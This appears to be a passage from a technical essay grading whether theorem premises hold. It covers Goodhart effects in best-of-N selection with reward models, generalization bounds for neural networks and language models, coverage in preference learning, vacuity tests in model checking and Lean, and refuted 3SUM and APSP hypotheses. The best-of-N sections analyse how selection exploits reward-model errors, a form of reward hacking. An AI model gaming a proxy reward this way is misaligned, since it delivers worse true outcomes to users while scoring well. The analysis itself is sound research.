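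Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a positive result that doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. If the two are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normal, selection keeps raising the true value as long as the value varies more than the error. The result can fail when the error varies more. For example, with a value of variance 1, an error of variance 4 and a correlation of −0.75, each extra point of proxy score comes with an average loss of a quarter point of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed error that depends on the true value so that selection drives the value to its minimum.

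*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies a simple form of selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 for incorrect ones. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one when N is roughly 3,000. If it is 1.5, this happens when N is about 7. An error independent of correctness would give both kinds of answer the same standard deviation, so either case would violate independence. Yano and colleagues report that their experiments with real reward models' scores were consistent with this theory.

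Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that normally distributed errors can even make selection worse than picking an answer at random, if the errors vary most for the worst answers. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Strong selection seldom backfired, and only in code generation. In a separate test on maths problems, when one reward model saw the answers without the questions, its accuracy peaked at 4 answers per problem and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256.

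The light-tail premise thus comes close to grade 5 for the reward models tested. Independence is more doubtful, since Kwa and colleagues infer from a drop in quality in experiments that it fails. They did not measure the errors directly, so independence has grade 2 for real reward models. A witness must meet every premise at once, so the reassuring theorem stays at grade 4, and its witnesses are mathematical distributions.

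### What a proof settles and a measurement leaves open

The proof about unhackable proxies covers every environment with finitely many states and actions, so researchers don't have to repeat it for each new model. Measurements of tails apply only to the reward models and kinds of text that were tested. The shape of the tail can even differ from prompt to prompt, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates it separately for each one.

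A measurement also applies only up to a certain strength of selection. Gui and colleagues show that picking the best of N answers depends mainly on the top 1/N of scores. If a reward model's only defect is in its top 0.1% of scores, the defect can change the average true reward by at most about 3% of its range when picking from 32 answers, but by up to 63% when picking from 1,000. A developer who has tested a reward model on 32 answers per prompt knows very little about what will happen with 1,000.

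## Generalization bounds and coverage: computing whether a guarantee says anything

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the cases it learned from. Researchers who prove such bounds often put real numbers into them to see whether the result improves on what everybody already knew. If it doesn't, they call the bound vacuous. Unlike a vacuous theorem, a vacuous bound may well have premises that hold, but its conclusion is too weak to be useful.

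### An error rate of at most 74

Suppose a learner receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from the same source, and then picks a classifier from a finite set H fixed in advance. The training error is the share of these examples that the classifier mislabels, and the true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the source.

For a single classifier chosen before anyone sees the data, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). But the learner chooses after seeing the data, so it may pick a classifier that was merely lucky. The chance that at least one of the |H| classifiers is that lucky is at most the sum of their individual chances, |H|·e^(−2mε²). Setting this sum equal to d and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − d, every classifier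 in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / (2m)).

With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and d = 5%, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11 billion. With a million examples, the square root comes to about 74, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1.

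The premises are easy to meet, though. A computer can draw a million examples at random from a fixed pool, and any network on a digital computer has finitely many settings. The theorem therefore gets grade 5 for such a learner even though its bound is vacuous, because the grades measure only whether the premises hold.

The bound improves if the learner gives some classifiers more weight in advance. Each classifier h has a weight P(h), the weights sum to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the bound. Researchers usually give more weight to classifiers with short descriptions, so for a network that compresses to C bits, the new term is about C·ln 2. To guarantee a gap below 10 percentage points with a million examples, the network would have to compress to about 29,000 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes.

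### The first useful numbers for a modern network

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) presented the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. The networks learned to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 55,000 training images. For one network with 471,000 parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, the formula above gives an upper bound of about 6.9 on the error rate, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

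Dziugaite and Roy trained each network as usual, then replaced each weight with a bell curve centred on its trained value. The network drew new weights from these curves each time it classified an image. They then adjusted the centres and widths of the curves to make the bound as small as possible. A PAC-Bayes bound like this one replaces ln|H| with the KL divergence between these curves and a set of curves fixed before training. If many weights can vary a lot without harming the results, their curves can be wide and the divergence is small. For this network it was 5,144 nats, compared with about 5.2 million nats for counting all the settings.

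The resulting error bound was 16%, and the randomized network's error on test images was about 3%. Bounds for the other networks went up to 22%. Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels and got a bound of 135%. Nobody can predict random labels correctly more than half the time, so a bound below 50% would have pointed to a mistake.

Even the 16% bound was unnecessary as a guarantee, because a simple calculation with 10,000 test images shows that the error is at most about half a percentage point above the measured rate. The bound was meant to explain why a network that could memorize its training data learns something more general.

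Dziugaite and Roy also checked some of the best existing bounds and found them vacuous on real networks, although many theorists thought these bounds explained generalization at least qualitatively. John Langford and Rich Caruana had computed non-vacuous bounds in 2001, but only for networks with two hidden units. After Dziugaite and Roy computed one for a modern network, it was harder to excuse vacuous bounds as unavoidable. Two years later, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) included being non-vacuous in a list of criteria for a good bound. Papers on language models now commonly report the score of random guessing next to their bounds.

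### Why a whole family of bounds can fail

The formula for finite sets holds for every classifier in H at once. Bounds with this property are called uniform convergence bounds, and Nagarajan and Kolter argue that they may be the wrong tool for deep learning.

Their experiments showed that a bound can get worse with more training data even as test error falls, which computing it at one training-set size would not reveal. In networks trained on handwritten digits, one image at a time, ten times as many examples cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised two well-known bounds by a factor of almost 5. The problem was less severe when the networks processed more images at a time.

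They also proved that uniform convergence fails completely in some cases. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label and many more that contain only noise. The classifier learns by adding up the training inputs with one label and subtracting those with the other. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the signal in a new input contributes 4 to the score for the correct label, and the noise typically shifts the score by about 1 in either direction. The classifier therefore makes a mistake on about 1 in 25,000 new inputs.

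On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 to the score, because the classifier has stored that noise. If we reverse the noise in all the training examples and leave everything else unchanged, the noise contributes −32, the score falls to about −28, and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong.

Reversed noise is as probable as the original, so the altered examples are an ordinary sample. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for almost all ordinary samples and all classifiers in the set, including this classifier on this sample. This classifier's true error is almost 0 and its error on the sample is 100%, so the bound must be almost 1. The bound stays almost 1 even if the set contains only classifiers that the method would actually learn, all of them accurate.

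The theorem assumes a bound that limits the gap in both directions, although in this example the gap is harmless because the sample makes the classifier look worse than it is. Nagarajan and Kolter say that existing tools, including PAC-Bayes, are in effect two-sided. They also assume training without explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. Their result is about the original classifier. Deleting its noise weights makes a small bound easy to prove, but for a different classifier. This is probably why their result is compatible with good bounds for randomized or compressed networks.

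The example meets every premise, so the theorem has grade 4. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that they trained on artificial data. They conjecture that deep networks in general behave like this.

### Bounds for language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of the bounds below limit the model's average log loss, measured in bits per token. Giving equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens results in a log loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

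*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats whole documents as the independent examples, because neighbouring words are not independent. For a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, this gave a bound of 70.76 bits. Training a drastically compressed version lowered the bound to 12.12 bits, but that version often produced ungrammatical text.

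In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens, instead of documents, as data points. They compared the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. These differences average out to zero whatever came before, which is enough to prove a similar bound without assuming that tokens are independent. Their dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, so the models needed much less compression. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each takes up about 14 billion bits, which adds only about 6 percentage points to the bound on how often its top guess is wrong. The same calculation adds about 20 points for a 70-billion-parameter model, so the larger model has a worse bound even though it predicts text better.

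Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the method by accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. In their worked example, the gap is at most 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, on top of a training loss of about 2 nats. Their bounds improve as models grow. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of features a model uses rather than by its size. Its bound for GPT-2 is only just informative, and rises to a vacuous 20.11 bits when the sample used to compute it shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000.

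| Model | Source | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, compressed | Lotfi and colleagues (2023) | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| GPT-2 small | *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The low bounds for the LLaMA2 models support a narrower conclusion. They limit the average loss if someone kept each passage in the dataset and redrew only its next token. The premises are so weak that they arguably have grade 5, but the bounds don't cover prompts outside the dataset, and chatbot users will type new prompts.

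Most people want a model to solve tasks rather than predict text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the share of tasks a model solves after training that rewards correct answers. The original model, Qwen3.5-4B, was fixed in advance, so only the changes made in training count towards complexity. Zhu and colleagues first trained a strong teacher model without restrictions, then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, each rounded to one of five values.

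In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. Beating the original model is a more useful and much harder test than beating random guessing.

### Good numbers with false premises

Zhu and colleagues assume that the training tasks are drawn independently from one source and that users' tasks come from the same source. Calculating the bound can't test these assumptions. Suppose the 10,000 examples in the earlier calculation are really 100 examples copied 100 times each. The formula still gives a gap of 2.2 percentage points, but the correct figure for 100 examples is 22.

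Lotfi and colleagues (2023) point out that independence depends on how one draws the samples, not on how similar the items are. Researchers can therefore satisfy the independence premise by drawing at random from a fixed dataset. The guarantee then applies to that dataset, so a user still needs a reason to think their own cases resemble it.

The database task has about 2.5 million questions on 16,583 databases, or roughly 153 per database. Treating the questions as independent may be reasonable when the bound is meant to cover new questions about the same databases, but not when it is meant to cover new databases, because questions about the same database are likely to share difficulties. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 16,583, and a penalty of 3 percentage points would grow by a factor of √153, to about 37 points.

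Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't hold for a new kind of task unless someone has labelled examples of it. With 1,000 such examples held out of training, the simple formula for one classifier gives a margin of about 4 percentage points, however large the model is. The theorem has grade 4 for tasks that users will bring in future, because nobody has measured whether these come from the same source.

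So the habit of computing bounds catches guarantees that are empty, but it doesn't catch false premises behind impressive numbers.

### Coverage in learning from human preferences

The source of the responses inevitably changes when developers train a model on a fixed set of human preferences. People compare pairs of responses from one model (the data policy), and developers use the comparisons to train a model that will respond differently (the target policy). The comparisons help only if responses like the target policy's appear in them often enough, an assumption called coverage.

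Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage with the ratio

(probability of a response under the target policy) / (its probability under the data policy),

averaged over the target policy's responses. A lower average is better, and 1 is the minimum. If the target policy always gives an answer that the data policy gives 1% of the time, the average is 100, and only about 1 in 100 recorded responses is that answer. The chi-squared penalty from the previous section is this average minus 1.

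The guarantee depends on the coverage assumption. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the largest such ratio for the best policy is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the data policy. If it is finite, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to it.

For language models, the ratio is normally finite because they give every token some probability, but it multiplies from token to token. Suppose the target policy always picks a particular next token, and the data policy picks that token two times out of three. The ratio is then 1.5 per token, and over 100 tokens it is 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17. The premise that the ratio is finite is true, but a guarantee that needs that many comparisons is as uninformative as a guarantee that an error rate is at most 74.

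### Weaker conditions, and whether anyone has measured them

Simple methods need the data to cover every policy they might choose, because a poorly covered policy can look excellent by mistake. Researchers have weakened this requirement to coverage of one good policy. Huang and colleagues do this for language models with a one-line change to a popular training method, which makes it avoid responses that the data cover badly. Their guarantee assumes that each response has a hidden score and that people's preferences between two responses depend only on the difference in scores. They prove that coverage of one policy is not enough for more general preferences. Single-policy coverage remains a common assumption, for example in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026). The weaker requirement also doesn't help with the 100-token answer, because the good policy itself has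 the enormous ratio.

Another approach counts similar responses as evidence about each other. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a definition of coverage by Zhan and colleagues that compares errors in the predicted reward instead of comparing probabilities. For instance, if the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct and polite, the data need to cover correct and polite answers, but not every wording.

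A bound can also give less weight to rare extreme ratios. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write N answers and keep the best. It measures how often a good source gives an answer that the model is at least N times less likely to write. If this happens 1% of the time, the loss from the other 99% is small, however extreme the ratios in that 1% are. In experiments on a graph puzzle, this measure didn't get worse with longer answers, while the KL divergence grew in proportion to length. The paper's main results assume realizability. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, adding the probability of reaching a badly covered situation to the error bound. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) averages over plausible models of the environment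 instead of assuming the worst one, and proves that the resulting condition is strictly weaker than the worst-case one.

All these conditions are hard to check. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard coefficient depends on the best policy, which is unknown, so people can only use rough substitutes. Chen and colleagues write that their measure can't be estimated in general either, because nobody knows how likely the data source is to produce a given text, except when the source is another model whose probabilities are available. They measured it for such a source in their puzzle experiments, but there seems to be no published estimate for a large language model trained on human preferences.

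If there are only two possible responses and the data policy gives each one half the time, the ratio is at most 2, so the coverage theorems have grade 4. For real language models, the premise that coverage is good enough for a useful guarantee has grade 2.

Developers could at least find out when coverage is bad. The average ratio is at least e^KL, where KL is the divergence, in nats, of the trained model from the data policy. Many developers already track this divergence. At 10 nats per response, the average ratio is at least 22,000.

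## Empty premises in hardware verification and computer-checked proofs

Putting numbers into a bound shows whether its conclusion is informative, but not whether anything meets its premises. Chip designers have had an automatic test for empty premises since the 1990s, and people who translate mathematics into Lean now use similar tests.

### Requests that never arrive

Engineers can check a chip design before it is manufactured by writing a mathematical model of the design and a list of properties it should have. A program called a model checker then explores every state the model can reach. If a property fails, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. If the property holds, most model checkers report only a pass.

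A typical property is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". If a mistake in the model prevents every component from sending requests, the property passes because there is no request that could go without a grant. Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant described this problem in 1994 as antecedent failure, because the antecedent, or "if" part, of the property never holds.

In 1997, Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh published an automatic test for vacuous passes. After a property such as "every request is followed by a grant" passes, the model checker replaces "a grant" with something impossible and runs again. The altered property can hold only if there are no requests, so if it also passes, the first pass was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run of the model that contains a request. Because the original property passed, a grant follows the request in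 that run. Beer and colleagues called such a run, in which the premise holds and the conclusion matters, an interesting witness.

*Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, extends the test to every part of a property and to a richer language for writing properties. A property now passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with anything without changing the result. To check this, the program usually has to try only one replacement for each occurrence of a part, either "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy. If the property still holds, it holds with any other replacement.

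The extended test also shows which premises are necessary. Replacing a premise with "true" has the same effect as deleting it, so if the property still passes, the premise was unnecessary.

### How often properties pass vacuously

Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), tested 588 properties of 88 models. Of the 470 properties that passed, 100 (about one in five) passed vacuously, and these came from 35 of the models. The 1997 method could handle 411 of the 588 properties and found only 34 vacuous passes.

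One of the models was a circuit for multiplying numbers, with the property that if a multiplication starts and both inputs are in a supported format, the output is in a supported format too. The 1997 method found no problem, because such multiplications do occur in the model. Purandare and Somenzi made 24 replacements, and the property still passed after 20 of them. They investigated and found two faults: nothing in the model set one of the circuit's inputs, and an overflow could corrupt the leading bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was always in a supported format, whatever the inputs were, which made the property's premises irrelevant and had hidden both faults.

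Some vacuity alarms are harmless. In a model of philosophers who share chopsticks, the test reported vacuous passes only because the property could be written more briefly. Purandare and Somenzi considered such alarms a reasonable tradeoff and wrote that most vacuous passes led to better verification.

The full test also usually took about as long as ordinary model checking. It needed about six altered properties for each property that passed, but these share most of their parts with the original, so the program evaluates them all together and reuses intermediate results.

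### Specifications that have no system yet

Many alignment theorems are about systems that do not exist, so nobody can run a model checker on those systems. Hardware engineers face a similar problem when they write the specification first and build the system from it. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues developed a test for this case in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*.

A specification is inherently vacuous if replacing one of its parts with the most demanding alternative gives an equivalent specification. For example, a specification might require that a grant eventually follows whenever the system is busy, and also whenever it is not busy. This is the same as requiring that a grant always eventually follows, so the condition about being busy has no effect. A specification that no system can satisfy also counts as inherently vacuous.

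Fisman and colleagues prove that a specification is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. For the main step in the proof, suppose that each part of the specification matters in at least one system that satisfies the specification. These systems can be combined into one that can start in any of them. The combined system still satisfies the specification, and every part matters in it.

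The premises of a theorem do not combine like this, because a witness must satisfy all of them at once, and separate examples for each premise don't show that one exists. The test still carries over to theorems, because it compares statements with each other and requires no example. For the kind of specification that Fisman and colleagues mainly study, the test runs in polynomial space, which is also enough to decide whether any system can satisfy the specification.

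### Contradictory hypotheses in Lean

As the problem about repeating words in the first section showed, Lean accepts theorems whose hypotheses contradict each other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* has a simpler example, about a whole number that is both negative and positive. With an absurd conclusion added, it takes three lines:

```
theorem broken (x : ℤ)
    (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) :
    x = 1000 := by omega
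```

The last word calls a procedure for simple arithmetic with whole numbers. It finds the contradiction between h₁ and h₂, and Lean accepts the theorem.

One remedy is to construct a witness in Lean that satisfies the hypotheses. Another is to keep the hypotheses, replace the conclusion with False, and search for a proof. Finding one shows that the theorem is vacuous, but a failed search leaves the question open, because the contradiction may just be hard to find.

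Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a tool called Nitpick that searches for small counterexamples. If Nitpick refutes the claim that a theorem's hypotheses imply False, its counterexample is an object that meets all of them, like the interesting witness in hardware verification. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, such tools are harder to build for Lean because its logic is richer.

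Mei and Douglas instead start from a finished proof. Their program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses.

This test flags the theorem about a list of zeros from the first section. The reference work lists the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version required their real parts to increase along the list. The function has zeros with positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero has the smallest positive real part and the list has no possible first entry. Every other method that Mei and Douglas compared accepted the statement.

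However, a vacuous theorem can pass their test if its proof reaches the conclusion in the ordinary way and never uses the contradiction.

All these tests look for premises that nothing meets, so they miss theorems whose premises have only trivial witnesses. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* contains an example, although it presents the premises as contradictory. The premises are that the numbers a₀, …, aₙ are strictly increasing and that the last equals the first. As printed, the translation allows n = 0, and a list of one number meets both conditions. A search for a contradiction would therefore fail, even though the theorem applies to no list of two or more numbers. These premises have grade 3, not grade 1. Similarly, no search could derive False from the condition on functions in the first section, because constant functions meet it. Someone would have to suspect that only constant functions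 meet it and try to prove that.

### Filtering machine translations

These tests became important when AI companies began translating large numbers of mathematical problems into Lean to train their models. An early example is *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024), in which a model translated about 870,000 problems. One translation assumed that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z. To remove such statements, Xin and colleagues had the model try to prove False from each statement's hypotheses, and discarded the statement if it succeeded. This test and a quality filter left 712,073 statements, of which at least 20% were still incorrect.

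They therefore also had the model try to prove the negation of each statement. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) uses the same method and gives the example "every natural number equal to 4 is prime", which the number 4 refutes. This catches false statements but not vacuous ones, because refuting "if P then Q" requires a case where P holds and Q fails, and P never holds in a vacuous theorem.

People make many translation errors too. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert review of two widely used collections of human-written Lean statements. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the statements in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a set of university exercises. The best AI judge tested was right about whether a translation was faithful 85.8% of the time.

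In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how much Lean's acceptance rate overstates the quality of machine translations. They gave 227 university-level statements to an AI agent that could test its translations in Lean and revise them. Lean accepted 87.2% of the results as well-formed, but two AI judges considered only 57.7% faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of this difference, finding that 23.8% of all the translations were well-formed but wrong.

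Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, rejected 54 well-formed translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a later review found real errors in only four of them. One of the two reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, so it reviewed some of its own translations. Zhang and colleagues had checked the review method against human labels, but only on the older agent's translations.

Most mistranslations are not vacuous. *Lean-GAP* (2026) looks for eleven suspicious patterns, such as a theorem whose conclusion is just "True" or a definition that makes a central concept hold for everything. It flagged 0.6% to 4.6% of the translations in its tests. These statements are empty because of their conclusions or definitions, so their premises may well hold.

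*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 398 mechanically certified defects in five collections. This total is not an error rate, because it counts several versions of the same collections separately. In half of the 398, a file asserts a statement as an axiom, which is a different kind of defect from an empty premise.

Stricter filters let fewer wrong translations through, but they also flag correct ones. On three sets of problems, between 4.4% and 15.7% of the translations that GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong. With the full set of checks used by Mei and Douglas, which includes numerical tests, the range fell to between 1.9% and 9.2%, but these checks also flagged between 15% and 45% of the correct translations. On three collections made by other people, the vacuity test alone raised 39 alarms, 21 of them false. For at least two of these collections it had no finished proofs, so it could only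 look for statements with trivial proofs.

### Testing definitions and auditing premises

Filters check one statement at a time, but an error in a definition affects every theorem that uses it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by Google DeepMind, asks contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition, because a wrong definition will often fail on an easy example. These tests and other basic facts about definitions make up 36.4% of the collection.

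Automated provers also regularly try to prove or disprove the statements in the collection. When people inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. Contributors have fixed 291 mistakes so far, some of which were already in the sources. For instance, one of Paul Erdős's problems needed several hypotheses that nobody had written down.

*AI4SLT* (2026) is the closest of these projects to alignment theory. It translates statistical learning theory, the source of many generalization bounds, into Lean. Three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI system that had written them. The system kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites. People then found counterexamples to the statements. The project recommends looking for counterexamples before attempting a proof, and rechecking the statement when a gap in its proof won't close.

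*The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56*, the geometry paper that takes published results as hypotheses, calls vacuity the most important failure that Lean's checks cannot rule out. The hypotheses could be false, or there might be no objects that satisfy the paper's definitions. Constructing known examples in Lean, such as the Wolf spaces, would rule out the second problem, but nobody has done so yet.

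To look for false hypotheses, the team gave an AI agent several hours to refute one of the published results or prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible. Such a theorem would have suggested that the premises contradicted each other. The team traced one problem to a published statement that was false, although its Lean translation was correct, and another to a mismatch between the Lean version and its source.

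### Trying the tests on two doors

The two doors from the section on ergodicity are simple enough to try some of these tests on. Suppose a theorem assumes a learner whose average regret is below 1/4 in every environment. With p again the probability of opening door A, and the conclusion replaced by False, the hypotheses for the two worlds become:

```
example (p : ℝ) (h₁ : 1 - p < 1/4)
    (h₂ : p < 1/4) : False := by linarith
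```

Adding h₁ and h₂ gives 1 < 1/2, the contradiction that the procedure linarith looks for. The theorem's premises therefore have grade 1. Lean's part is easy because Hutter had already done the hard part, picking these two worlds out of all possible environments. A program that started from the words "in every environment" would have to find them itself.

The hardware test works on Kosoy's theorem about an advisor who never takes a fatal action. In a two-door example, the theorem has two main premises: the true world is on the agent's list of hypotheses, and the advisor never opens the bad door. The conclusion is that the agent ends up behind the good door.

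The first step is to replace the theorem's conclusion with something impossible. The altered theorem fails because there is a run in which the agent delegates and the advisor opens the good door. This run, which gave the original theorem its grade of 4, is an interesting witness.

The next test is to remove one premise at a time. Without the premise about the advisor, the agent can end up behind the bad door, as the section on ergodicity showed. Without the premise that the true world is on the agent's list, the list might contain only world 1 when the true world is world 2. Door A is safe in world 1, so the agent opens it and loses everything. The result therefore depends on both premises. It doesn't depend on the agent considering the two worlds equally likely, since the agent delegates whatever their probabilities are, as long as both worlds stay on its list.

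A model checker could run the same test on much larger finite environments. But Kosoy's theorem covers infinitely many environments and gives the rate at which regret shrinks, so no finite set of cases can confirm it.

### Which alignment theorems could be tested now

The placeholder test needs a finished proof in Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one for a version of their debate theorem, so someone could run the test on it now. Theorems about finite games and small mazes are also good candidates, because such games and mazes should be fairly easy to construct in Lean.

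The theorems that use reflective oracles are harder to check in Lean, because translating their witness from the pen-and-paper proof would mean formalizing the whole search for consistent answers. Looking for a contradiction would be pointless, since that proof already shows there is none. A proof assistant cannot replace measurement for premises about actual systems, such as the independence of a panel's errors.

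An audit like the one in the geometry project would probably be most useful for the 2023 theorem about Self-AIXI, whose "reasonable off-policy" premise is still open. The theorem would move out of grade 2 if an AI agent constructed an example that meets all the premises or derived a contradiction from them. Someone would first have to translate the definitions into Lean and test them on easy cases, because a mistake in the translation could make either result meaningless.

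## Theorems built on conjectures: complexity theory and cryptography

A proof assistant is little help when a theorem's premise is a famous open problem. Computer scientists can seldom prove that a problem is hard, meaning that no program solves it quickly. In cryptography and in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, they usually assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and derive the difficulty of many others from that. In October and November 2026, several assumptions shared by hundreds of theorems turned out to be false.

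### Two hypotheses about speed

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A standard method sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for the other two by moving inward from both ends. This takes about n steps per number, or n² in total. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method can reduce the exponent below 2, so even n^1.99 steps would not be enough for long lists.

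The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every pair of towns in a road network. A textbook method takes each of the n towns and checks, for every pair, whether a route through that town is shorter. This takes about n³ steps, and the APSP hypothesis was that no method could get the exponent below 3.

The evidence for the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses was mostly that people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. Bill Gasarch wrote down the reasons for believing the hypotheses in about 2024 and published the list after the fact, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He noted that failed attempts are not mathematical evidence. The better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP had further support, because a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nothing similar was known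 for 3SUM or APSP, so both hypotheses had grade 2.

### How a reduction makes other problems hard

We can turn a 3SUM problem whose numbers are all different into the problem of checking whether any three of n points in the plane lie on one line. To do this, we replace each number x with the point (x, x³). Three of these points lie on a line exactly when their x-values add up to zero. For example, 1, 2 and −3 become (1, 1), (2, 8) and (−3, −27), which all lie on the line y = 7x − 6.

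The translation takes only about n steps, so a fast test for points on a line would also solve 3SUM quickly. If the 3SUM hypothesis is true, no such test exists. A translation like this is called a reduction, and it gives a theorem of the form "if 3SUM needs about n² steps, so does this problem." Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars published this and many other reductions in geometry in 1995.

Some reductions work in both directions. In GeomBase, points lie on three horizontal lines at heights 0, 1 and 2, and the problem is to decide whether a non-horizontal line passes through three of them. Points at horizontal positions a, c and b, from bottom to top, line up exactly when a + b = 2c. This is 3SUM in another form, so a fast algorithm for either problem gives one for the other. In *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams likewise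 proved that either APSP and a list of other problems all have algorithms with an exponent below 3, or none of them does.

### One algorithm against both hypotheses

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. The savings are useless in practice. Even ignoring the enormous constant factors, a list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new 3SUM method ran twice as fast as the old one. But the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent, however small, so both hypotheses now have grade 1.

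An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm in a session of 16 million tokens without human input. An employee had only asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on the hardness of a related problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result, and Anthropic used a model to check the main theorems in Lean.

The algorithm solves a version of the problem of finding which links in a network belong to a triangle. Researchers had reduced both 3SUM and APSP to this problem to show that it was hard. Since either hypothesis would have been enough, many of them regarded it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. The new algorithm handles networks in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the other two, and the old reductions turn it into algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. These refute both hypotheses,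 which had seemed to be independent reasons to believe the problem was hard.

Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu started from more cautious premises in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, using versions of the hypotheses that allow arbitrary real numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute those too, with the help of a reduction that Chan and colleagues had designed to prove hardness.

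### What is left of a dependent theorem

A theorem of the form "if 3SUM needs about n² steps, so does this problem" is still true, but now only because its premise is false. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) calls such lower bounds "vacuous". Whether a faster 3SUM algorithm also speeds up the other problem depends on the direction of the reduction.

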